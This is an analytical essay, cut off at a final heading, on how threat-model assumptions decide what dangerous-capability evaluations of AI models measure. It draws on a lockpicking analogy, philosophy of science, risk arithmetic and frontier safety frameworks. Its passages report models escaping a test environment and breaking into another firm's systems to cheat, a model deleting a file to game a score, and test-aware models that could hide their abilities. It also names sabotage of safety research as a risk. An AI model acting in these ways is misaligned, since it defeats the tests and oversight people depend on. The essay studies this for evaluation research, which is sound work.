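# How threat-model assumptions determine what dangerous-capability evaluations measure

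## What dangerous-capability evaluations are and where threat models enter

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could lead to severe harm, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a power company's network. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and a few governments and independent groups run their own. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and what safeguards to add.

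Evaluators cannot test for catastrophe directly, for example by asking volunteers to release a pathogen, so they test something smaller and safer and infer the danger from the results. That inference depends on a threat model, an account of how the harm would come about: who acts, what they want, the steps they take, the resources they have and what AI adds. (The term does not refer to the AI model being tested.) *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, states that defining "dangerous capability" requires a threat model.

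The list of capabilities in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) became the field's common starting point. Its nine entries are cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (breaking out of its environment, earning money and running other AI systems). The paper defines extreme risks as those of damage on the order of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars, or of social and political disruption on a similar scale.

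That list already reflects threat models. Most of the entries are offensive skills that a human attacker could use, but situational awareness is included because it would help a model that was trying to evade its overseers. Someone who thinks no model will ever try to do that has much less reason to test for it.

Shevlane and colleagues also separated capability, what a model can do, from propensity, what it tends to do when left to act. Harm can arise through misuse, in which a person deliberately uses the model to cause it, or through misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers and users did not intend. A model that helps a poisoner as instructed is dangerous without being misaligned. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm *assuming* misuse or misalignment. A capability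 test therefore assumes harmful intent and measures whether the model's capabilities are enough to carry it out.

That is sensible as caution, but it leaves open whose intent to assume and what that person already has. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". The same model may therefore matter a great deal to a well-equipped laboratory and hardly at all to a person without one. The separation between capability and propensity can also fail in practice, when a test of what models can do produces evidence of what they would do. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cyber test had escaped the test environment and broken into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped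 them cheat.

### Kinds of test

Question sets take the fewest resources to run of any format. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, for instance, uses multiple-choice questions to measure a model's hazardous knowledge. Evaluators can run it in hours and compare models over time. But Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* that a model can earn the same mark by guessing, by eliminating the wrong options or by understanding the subject.

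Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal and let it act. In the standard cyber version, "capture the flag", the model must break into a deliberately flawed system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Agent tasks come closer to real work, but models find unintended ways to score well on them. Gekker and colleagues describe a debugging task that scored a model on whether its output matched a certain file. The model deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score.

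In expert red-teaming, specialists probe a model by hand, trying to get past its safeguards or draw out help with a harmful project. A human trial, or uplift study, gives some participants the AI model and others only the tools they would otherwise have, such as an internet connection. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. This format most directly measures how much a model helps people misuse it, but differences between participants make the results noisy. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a study of attack planning in which participants' own expertise mattered more than access to a language model.

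The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes three ways companies combine these formats in its report *Frontier Capability Assessments*. In a relative assessment, evaluators check whether a new model is weaker than, or similar to, one the developer has already judged safe to release. A bottleneck assessment tests the model on the step that specialists believe holds attackers back, so failure there is reassuring. A threat simulation runs a large part of the scenario from end to end, for example by having novices attempt a harmless version of a core laboratory sequence with and without the model.

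Developers tend to start with a relative assessment, which takes little work because it compares a new model with an older one that was already cleared, and move to the other methods as models become more capable. All of these methods depend on a threat model, but in different ways. A relative assessment relies on the threat model used to clear the older model, which evaluators may not re-examine. In a simulation, evaluators don't have to guess the bottleneck, but they still have to choose a scenario and decide who is in it.

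### From a worry to a decision

Gekker and colleagues, who build cyber evaluations at the firm Pattern Labs, recommend starting with the decision at stake, then defining a threat model, a critical capability and a threshold. Building the test brings the number of stages to five. To illustrate them, suppose a town council wants to know whether a new lockpicking manual helps burglars, and will ask shops to withdraw it if it does.

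The council starts by choosing a harm to test for, and picks home burglary because residents complain about it. The manual might be more useful to car thieves, or to landlords who want to get into their tenants' flats, but a burglary test would not detect either use. Shevlane and colleagues openly set aside structural risks, which depend heavily on how AI interacts with society, politics and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. They also set aside harm from models that do important jobs badly, and they named "unknown threat models" as a limitation of the whole approach. A reader who sees only a score cannot tell which harms the evaluators left out.

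The next element is a pathway, a particular sequence of steps that ends in the harm. The council pictures a teenager who tries front doors on a quiet street, picks a lock and leaves with a laptop. The manual would be of little use to a professional crew, who can already pick locks, or to a dishonest lodger, who has a key. Gekker and colleagues give a similar example, in which an imaginary decision-maker fears that software developers without security training could use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then narrows the worry to developers who work at the sites. These insiders don't need to research the target from outside, so the evaluators leave out reconnaissance and concentrate on moving from machine to machine within the network. If the decision-maker had feared outsiders, the evaluators would have included reconnaissance, but a reader can't tell from the score which attacker they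 had in mind.

Most pathways have many steps and evaluators can test only some of them, so the third stage is to pick the step that AI might change. The obvious candidate is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of overall success. The council chooses lockpicking. Suppose the manual raises a novice's chance of opening a front door from 20 to 60 per cent. The same result can mean different increases in burglary in different towns, depending on the other steps, such as finding an empty house, avoiding the neighbours and selling the laptop. If the steps are independent and everything else goes right half the time, the chance of a successful burglary rises from 10 to 30 per cent. If everything else goes right one time in a hundred, it rises from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent. If most people in town leave a back window open, the burglar doesn't need to pick the lock at all.

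The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges the corresponding problem for AI. In its example, specialists have treated devising new biological threats as a bottleneck, but a model could fail a test of that skill and still help an attacker in ways nobody tested. Two models that each fail when tested alone might also make up for each other's weaknesses, with one supplying the ideas and the other the practical detail. Evaluators judge which step matters before they have any score, and the score cannot confirm that judgement.

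The council cannot send volunteers out to burgle houses, so it uses a proxy task, a safe stand-in for the dangerous one. Volunteers get ten minutes to open a practice lock on a bench in good light. This is easier than a real burglary in that there is no dog or neighbour to avoid. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same observation about uplift trials, whose organisers may supply the goal, laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to find. The proxy is also harder than a real burglary in that a burglar might practise for a month. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that studies that are too short may underestimate real adversaries for this reason, and recommends that evaluators justify which tier of attacker their test environment represents.

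AI evaluations also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out a model's best performance. Developers may test versions with reduced safety restrictions, since a motivated attacker could probably get around those restrictions. Even so, a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that evaluators didn't try hard enough to elicit it. It may also mean that the model behaved differently because it recognised the test, which some models can now do, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

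Evaluators could at least measure how well a proxy predicts results on other tasks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a minimum, for example an R² above 0.25 on similar tasks, before anyone extends a proxy result to dissimilar ones. R² is the share of the variation in outcomes that a prediction accounts for, so a proxy could meet this minimum and still leave almost three quarters of the variation unexplained. Even this low threshold would make evaluators show some of the link between test results and real-world outcomes, which a test score alone cannot establish.

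The last stage is a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the council acts. For their insider case, Gekker and colleagues suggest code that spreads through the network and causes damage 10 per cent of the time. Whether a given success rate is dangerous depends partly on how many attempts an attacker gets. A burglar who can try a hundred doors unnoticed, with a 5 per cent chance at each, will almost certainly get into at least one house, while a thief with the same chance but only one attempt at a vault will probably fail. Gekker and colleagues therefore call it "a threat-model specific question" whether a model that succeeds at 5 per cent of its tasks is dangerous.

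A threshold also needs a baseline. If people can already get the same information from books, a model that provides it may add nothing. In biology and similar fields, developers can use expert performance as the baseline and treat it as reassuring when novices using the model score well below it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this assumes novices well short of expert level would not pose an unacceptable risk. That assumption may be right, but test scores can't confirm it, because it depends on what such novices could do outside the test and how much risk people should accept.

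### Who runs the tests and what follows from a score

The developers do much of the testing themselves, since they have the deepest access to their models. Outside the companies, METR, a non-profit research group, focuses on what models can do autonomously. It began as ARC Evals, which tested GPT-4 and Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. SecureBio, another non-profit, builds tests of biological knowledge. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models.

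The American counterpart, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) dates its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to 2024. The centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This matters here because outsiders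 can examine a threat model only if someone publishes it. More information is public about method. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites public comment on draft practices for uplift studies ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI).

AI companies use evaluation scores in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link capability thresholds to tests and safeguards. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all issued one. A typical threshold is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches a threshold, some frameworks require particular safeguards, and others require a second assessment of the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind's framework,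 quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of testing.

Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreement after the results are in does more damage. This is good advice for anyone deciding on a deadline. Early agreement settles what the company will do at a given score, but not whether a catastrophe would follow the pathway on which the threshold is based.

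Suppose two advisers to the council both accept that the volunteers opened the lock 60 per cent of the time. One believes that locks keep burglars out of houses, and wants the manual off the shelves. The other believes that neighbours keep burglars out and that most burglars come in by the window anyway, and so sees nothing to worry about. Philosophers of science call an observation theory-laden when its content or meaning depends on a prior theory, and the advisers' disagreement seems to be an example. With AI, the stakes are far higher and there are few past catastrophes to show which view is right. Can two experts who disagree about how a catastrophe would happen learn the same thing from the same score?

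## Why the same score can support different conclusions

The council's two advisers accept the same result but disagree about the danger. Their disagreement has a precedent in eighteenth-century chemistry. Joseph Priestley tested an unknown gas by running it into a tube of water, adding a second gas and noting how far the water level moved. He believed that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and he took the change in level as a measure of the phlogiston in the sample. He taught the method to Antoine Lavoisier, who later decided that there was no phlogiston and that burning things take up oxygen. Both men read the tube correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), Lavoisier went on reporting the same water levels as Priestley, but he now took them as a measure of oxygen.

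### How theory enters an observation

The philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is "theory-laden" because what people already know shapes what they observe. Four years later, Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that scientists with different theories may not even attend to the same things. *Disambiguating the Theory-Dependence of Observation thesis (TDOT)* (2011), a rough taxonomy of such claims, describes Hanson's wording as vague, and the wording does cover several different ideas. For AI tests, it matters whether people use a theory to choose what to observe, to build the instrument or to interpret the result. Brewer and Lambert also separate these uses in *The Theory-Ladenness of Observation*, and find evidence for each in psychology experiments or the history of science.

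Kuhn used a pendulum as an example of choosing what to observe. A follower of Aristotle would have seen a stone falling with difficulty, and would have measured its weight, the height it fell from and the time it took to come to rest. Galileo saw a circular motion, and measured the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Similarly, an evaluator who worries about people using a model to poison others and one who worries about the model copying itself will run different tests on the same model, and neither will learn much from the other's results.

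Instruments also depend on theory. A doctor who reads a thermometer relies on claims about how liquids respond to heat, and about whether a thermometer in that position follows the patient's temperature. If those claims are false, the reading is worthless, even if the doctor has never thought about them. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, early in the twentieth century, that a physicist cannot adjust an instrument or interpret a reading without theory. In AI testing, the instrument is usually a safe task used as a proxy for a dangerous one, and evaluators rely on a claim about how performance on the two tasks is related.

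*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents answered scientific questions from supplied data. When the researchers withdrew or reversed the evidence, the answers often stayed the same. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude averaged 95 per cent accuracy by the ordinary measure but only 41 per cent when an answer had to follow the evidence. Hiding the names of the genes made agents more responsive to reversed evidence, which suggests that they had been relying on prior knowledge. An evaluator whose threat model is a novice in need of textbook biology could reasonably rely on the 95 per cent figure, but one concerned about a model that can interpret new experiments should give more weight to the 41 per cent figure.

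### No test checks one assumption alone

Duhem also argued that a hypothesis does not lead to a prediction by itself, because the physicist needs assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions. When the prediction fails, the physicist learns that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but not which. Newton thought that light was a stream of particles, and his system implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. Duhem held that this counted against Newton's system as a whole, and that physicists determined to keep the particles could have changed some other part.

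The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, in what is now called the Duhem-Quine thesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates it with two planets. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's mechanics and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, which led them to Neptune in 1846. They tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit the same way, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, did not exist. Mercury's orbit had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity.

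Suppose an evaluator tests the hypothesis that a model could guide a novice through an attack. She assumes that the attack requires a certain skill and that her team can get the model to show whatever skill it has. If all three are true, the model should pass a test of that skill, but it fails. The developer rejects the hypothesis and concludes that the model is safe. A critic keeps the hypothesis and argues that the team tested the wrong skill or didn't try hard enough to elicit it. Both positions are consistent with the score. They may not be equally reasonable, but the reasons for preferring one must come from outside that test.

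### What a test is supposed to measure

Psychologists address part of this problem through the idea of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is said to measure. *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai et al., 2025) adapts a four-level scheme from the social sciences. The top level is the background concept, which includes everything people mean by a term. Researchers narrow it to a systematised concept, an explicit definition that connects the term to things they can observe. They then build instruments from the definition, such as tasks and scoring rules, and use them to obtain measurements.

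The background concept "dangerous cyber capability" covers everything from guessing a password to shutting down a power grid. A systematised version might be "the ability to help an employee with no security training disable the control system of a water plant". The instrument could be a simulated plant with a script that checks whether the pumps have stopped, and the measurement could be 12 successes in 40 attempts. Evaluators mostly choose what to observe when they narrow the background concept to a definition, here by settling on an employee rather than a foreign intelligence service. They build theory into the instrument when they decide that a simulated plant is enough like a real one. Interpretation begins when someone uses the 12 out of 40 to draw a conclusion about employees or about cyber danger in general.

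Wallach and colleagues observe that AI researchers often go from the background concept to the instrument without writing a definition in between. A plant engineer could dispute a written definition but would have trouble disputing a scoring script. Without the definition, two people who distrust a score also can't easily tell whether they disagree about the concept or the instrument. They need to know which, because testing the wrong attacker requires a different fix from a bug in the script.

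Their scheme includes several ways to check validity, but some of the most useful are hard to apply to catastrophes. Predictive validity is the extent to which measurements predict something outside the test. Checking it fully here would require seeing whether attacks followed the release of high-scoring models. Convergent validity is agreement with other established measures of the same thing. It is easier to check, but two tests that share a threat model may give similar results even if the threat model is wrong.

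*Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile because of what would happen if someone struck it, and its fragility is measured by finding the force at which it breaks. A model's capability is likewise a relationship between how demanding a task is and how likely the model is to succeed. An average score over a mix of tasks doesn't measure that relationship. The paper illustrates this with someone who has no theory of heat and tests a cup of tea with eight indicators, including tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands. Five of the eight respond, so the tester records a temperature of 62.5 per cent. That number would tend to be higher if the tea were hotter, but also if more of the indicators were chocolate.

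This matters more for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, because evaluators have to extrapolate from tasks they can safely run to tasks they can't. Engineers do this when they estimate a material's maximum load without breaking it, but they know which quantities to vary. Voudouris and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows which features of a cyber task make it hard for a language model. They also doubt that uplift studies measure the model at all, because the participants can affect the results more than the AI does. They cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which nearly half were meant to measure something whose definition was contested or missing.

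Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, show how the conclusion drawn from the same answers depends on the choice of theory. One family of statistical models from educational testing assumes that a person can solve a problem only by having every skill it involves. A related family assumes that any one of the skills is enough. Suppose an AI model can write malicious code but can't deceive an employee. It can't carry out an attack that needs both skills, but it can carry out one that needs only one or the other. A test of deception alone gives the same score of zero in both cases. More generally, *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) says that researchers need further assumptions to draw valid larger conclusions from a score.

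The conclusion a score supports depends heavily on those assumptions. Suppose a model were only a look-up table that stored an expert answer to every question in a biological weapons test. It would get full marks but be useless to anyone who asked a question that wasn't in the test. Real models don't work like that, but people know this from how developers build and train them and from experience with them elsewhere, and could not have learned it from the marks. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) recommends checking whether a test can distinguish the claimed capability from simpler behaviour that would earn the same result.

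### From a failed test to a safe model

When a model does badly on a dangerous-capability evaluation, developers tend to treat this as reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out what has to be true for the reassurance to hold. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that is concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. Written as an argument, their list for existing models comes to this:

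1. The evaluators considered all the relevant pathways to harm.
2. No model can do the dangerous task unless it can also do the proxy task.
3. The evaluators drew out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed the proxy task.

Therefore the model cannot cause the harm.

Only the failure itself is a test result. If the evaluators overlooked a pathway, the conclusion holds only for the harms on their list. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify the claim that they have covered the pathways for misuse, since they would need to consider only what human attackers could think of, though a well-resourced state would be hard to match. They are much more doubtful about a model acting on its own, which may notice pathways that people do not. Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), gives the example of a language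 model trained partly on genomic data that might spot biological threats humans miss.

Failing a proxy test is evidence of safety only if no one could cause the harm without being able to do the proxy task. Otherwise, a model can fail the proxy and still succeed at the dangerous task. Evaluators often choose a proxy because it resembles the dangerous task, but resemblance doesn't show that the proxy is necessary. Arguing from a passed test to danger requires the converse assumption, that being able to do the proxy task is enough, or nearly enough, to cause the harm. A single task will rarely support both arguments, so evaluators should decide in advance which one to make.

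Inadequate elicitation can hide most of what a model can do. In 2024, CyberSecEval 2 reported that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflow flaws, errors that let an attacker overwrite parts of a program's memory. A team working on Project Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding (the software and tools around it), and it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when it could try several times. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations establish lower bounds on what a model can do, not upper bounds. This may be tolerable for misuse, because evaluators only need to be better at eliciting the model's capabilities than the attackers they are worried about. If the fear is that the model itself will misbehave, evaluators have to get close to its true limit, and they have no reliable way of knowing when they have.

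A second imaginary model, the counterpart of the look-up table, recognises every evaluation input and passes it to a harmless component, which answers badly. It handles all other inputs itself, with full skill. Its test results are identical to those of a harmless model, and adding more questions that it recognises as test questions would not expose it. This model is also contrived, though less so than the look-up table, since some models can now detect when they are being tested. Evaluators who rule it out rely either on a view about how training shapes models or on an examination of the model's internal workings, which they also need a theory to interpret.

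Premises can be useful without being certain, but doubts about them add up. An evaluator who is 80 per cent confident in each of the first three, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 51 per cent confident that all three hold. The model may be safe even if one of them is false, but with this much doubt, even a clear test result can give only weak support for concluding that it is safe. This is partly why Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify their assumptions.

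### The arithmetic of a pathway

The argument above is about whether a model could cause harm at all. People who must decide on safeguards also need to know how much harm to expect. The formula for that extends the lockpicking calculation from one pathway to all of them:

risk = the sum, over all pathways, of (attempts × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ × harm)

Attempts is the number of times people or models start a pathway in a given period. Each p is the probability of completing one step, given success at the steps before it, and harm is the damage if every step succeeds. The risks add across pathways because any one pathway is enough to cause harm.

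Suppose an attack on a water plant has five steps. The attacker has to get into the office network, find a way from there to the control system, break into it, work the pumps and valves correctly, and avoid notice until the damage is done. Evaluators test only the first step. Novices manage it 30 per cent of the time without AI and 90 per cent with it. Two experts, Anna and Ben, read the report and accept both figures.

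Anna thinks that water plants are badly defended and puts each of the other four steps at 0.9, so she estimates that the chance of a successful attack rises from about 0.20 to 0.59. Ben has worked in such plants and thinks that attackers generally get stuck later in an attack. He puts the same four steps at 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, so he estimates that the chance rises from 0.0015 to 0.0045. If there are 20 attempts a year, Anna expects successful attacks to increase from about four a year to twelve, and Ben expects them to increase from one every 33 years to one every 11. Anna would want strong safeguards before release, while Ben might reasonably decide that the money would do more good elsewhere.

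They still agree that the model has tripled the risk from this pathway, but that estimate assumes that AI changes only the tested step. If AI also made attacks cheap enough that people attempted 200 a year instead of 20, the risk would have risen thirtyfold, but the test result would be the same.

Anna's view can be partly checked. If she is right about the steps and the attempts, water plants should already be suffering about four successful attacks a year without AI. If they aren't, she is wrong about at least one of them. But if people tried this only once a decade, even Anna would expect about one success in fifty years, so a record with no successful attacks would be only weak evidence against her. Where attempts are rare, experts can hold very different threat models for a long time without either being shown to be wrong.

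An attacker might also get in through the company that supplies the plant's software, a pathway that nobody tested. AI might raise the chance of success by that route from 0.001 to 0.05. With the same number of attempts and the same harm, the route would then carry about eleven times the risk that Ben sees in the tested pathway. Or AI might make no difference to that route, and the score on the office network would be 90 per cent in either case.

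The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that science is often in this position. As mechanics progressed from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and today's theories, he says, the evidence people had for each theory also supported later theories that no one had yet thought of. He calls these "unconceived alternatives". His critics answer that scientists needn't give up a good theory until someone produces an actual rival, and an evaluator could similarly offer to test a pathway once someone names it. That is a fair rule for deciding which scientific theories to believe, but it is riskier for deciding which models to release, because the first person to name the pathway may be an attacker.

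### Is this a special fault?

A philosopher of science might find this unremarkable, because every measurement depends on theory, including those made with thermometers and brain scanners, and science still works. Many philosophers no longer see this dependence as a defect, since a number in a notebook is useless to someone without the background assumptions to interpret it. Relying on a theory also doesn't guarantee a result that supports it. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he designed his oil-drop experiment, yet his results could have shown otherwise. Larry Laudan accused those who draw radical conclusions from Duhem and Quine of moving from a weak and fairly trivial claim to a much stronger one. Brewer and Lambert find that theory strongly affects what people perceive only when the evidence is ambiguous or poor, or the judgement is difficult.

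It would be a mistake to reject capability evaluations merely because they rest on assumptions. But theory-laden measurement works well under certain conditions, and dangerous-capability evaluations often don't meet them. Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, suggests that an observation can be a fair test when the theories behind it are independent of the theory under test. A bottleneck assessment does test the AI model, which can pass or fail. But evaluators use the same threat model to choose which step to test and to interpret the score, so neither result counts against the threat model.

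Other safety fields have also had a steady supply of accidents to learn from, which AI evaluators mostly lack. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) describe how the car industry first blamed crashes on bad driving and responded with driver education, licences and laws against drunk driving. People kept dying, so attention turned to seat belts and how well a car protects its occupants in a crash. Later, European rules widened the idea of a safe car to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. Each change was in effect a new threat model, made because crashes were common and people counted them. Nobody wants to wait for engineered pandemics to happen before correcting the threat models for them.

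Physicists who study black holes can't visit one to check their assumptions either, but they have partial remedies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists five, including looking for independent evidence and relaxing an assumption to see how much the result changes, then widening the error bars to match. An evaluator could relax the assumptions about the water plant in the same way. An honest report would put the chance of a successful attack with AI between 0.0045 and 0.59, depending on the four steps that nobody tested. That range is very wide, but it would at least direct attention to the control system, where Anna and Ben disagree.

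### Do capabilities rise together?

A more practical objection is that the choice of tests hardly matters, because AI capabilities tend to rise together. A model that is better at getting into an office network will probably also be better at finding its way around a control system, planning an attack and avoiding detection. If so, any decent test indicates general ability, and evaluators needn't worry about which step to measure. In the strongest form of this objection, the disagreement disappears. If AI raises all five steps to 0.9, Anna and Ben both arrive at 0.59, however far apart they started.

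This is a good reason to take a broad jump in ability seriously even when no particular test has raised concern, and it supports relative assessments. But it assumes that AI can help with every step. Suppose Ben gave working the pumps and valves a chance of 0.1 because someone has to be inside the plant to turn them by hand. Even if AI raised the chance of every other step to 0.9, the overall chance of success would be only 0.066, about a ninth of Anna's figure. General ability scores can't show whether AI could get an attacker past that step, because the answer depends on how water plants work. The same question arises for the physical steps in making a biological weapon.

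Even if every step did depend on general ability, evaluators would still need to know how much ability is dangerous. A rising score on a general test shows that a model is becoming more capable, but not how close it is to being dangerous. To set that threshold, evaluators would have to work out what a model at each score could help an attacker do, which again requires a threat model.

The correlation could also make tests for precursor capabilities less useful. Developers hope these tests will give early warning by detecting milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a precursor and the dangerous capability may arise at the same time if both result from a third factor. General ability would be an obvious candidate. The more tightly capabilities rise together, the less time a developer may have between the first warning and the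 dangerous capability.

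## How companies and governments choose which dangers to test

Evaluators test only for dangers that someone has judged worth testing for. The council in the lockpicking example chose burglary because residents complained about it. AI developers have to choose among harms that mostly haven't happened, so they need other criteria, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both published theirs. Developers write threat models and tests for the dangers that meet their criteria, and usually set thresholds that can delay a release. A danger that doesn't meet them may still get some research, or a team that watches for misuse, but it is much less likely to delay a model.

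### Anthropic's four criteria

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in February, has an appendix on how it sets its priorities. It considers:

1. how much damage the threat could do, and how likely that damage is;
2. whether AI has a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions already contribute;
3. whether the scenario holds up against historical analogies, with lower priority for attacks that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there are specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern;
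4. some additional factors, such as whether work on this threat would help with others, and whether the harm would come with so little warning that prevention is the only good option.

The first criterion is roughly expected damage, or probability times harm. Anthropic sometimes makes rough estimates of this and sometimes reasons informally.

The exercise produced four categories of risk. In the first, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to obtain known kinds of chemical or biological weapon. In the second, better-resourced teams, possibly including experts, use it to make new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The third is sabotage, in which a model with wide access to an organisation's systems tampers with them, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The fourth is automated research and development, where the worry is that models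 speed up technical progress so much that they upset the balance of power within and between countries, or cause a catastrophe themselves if they have dangerous goals.

Sabotage is on the list mainly because of what it could lead to. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. If the catastrophe has probability p and would do harm H, raising p by half adds 0.5pH to the expected harm, so Anthropic treats such sabotage as nearly as serious as the catastrophe itself. But this ranking is only as reliable as the estimate of pH, because someone who finds the catastrophe far-fetched has little reason to worry about a 50 per cent increase in its likelihood.

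A company can also keep a category on its list but change how it recognises the danger. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026).

### OpenAI's five criteria and Google DeepMind's list

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has stricter rules, at least on paper, because a danger has to meet all five criteria to become what OpenAI calls a Tracked Category:

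1. Plausible: someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
4. Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools available in about 2021.
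5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or would have no feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met all five criteria. It put five other dangers into Research Categories, where it works on threat models and tests but has not set the same kind of threshold. These are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance on tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI removed persuasion, which was on the earlier list, from the framework.

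An internal group of OpenAI leaders reviews and approves the threat models. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed the five criteria. This is a reason for caution when several companies' lists agree, because companies that borrow each other's rules and consult the same industry body tend to produce similar lists even if they have all missed the same danger.

OpenAI may soon change the criteria. After the July escape from its test environment, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its current framework and would revise the framework. Two weeks later, it was still using the framework's thresholds when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks.

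Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation under misuse, and puts machine-learning research and misalignment in a second group. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* counts four versions of the framework between May 2024 and April 2026, and Anthropic has published eight versions of its policy since September 2023. Anyone comparing the safety results of two models released a year apart should therefore check that the company tested for the same dangers.

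### What the law adds

Companies that make the most capable general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the European Union's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model might pose.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has a narrower definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

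- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

OpenAI addresses both sets of rules in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, so the company now works with two lists that define serious harm very differently. A billion dollars of damage from one incident is enough under the Frontier Governance Framework, while the Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at hundreds of billions.

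The legal document also includes harmful manipulation, but OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and has not defined capability levels for it, as it has for the other three. Legislators can evidently get a company to list a danger without getting it to develop a test. OpenAI thinks monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand.

California's law partly enforces promises that companies write themselves. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is not yet clear what counts as a violation. This liability makes published promises more credible, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to make fewer promises and word them loosely.

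### Government testers and their mandates

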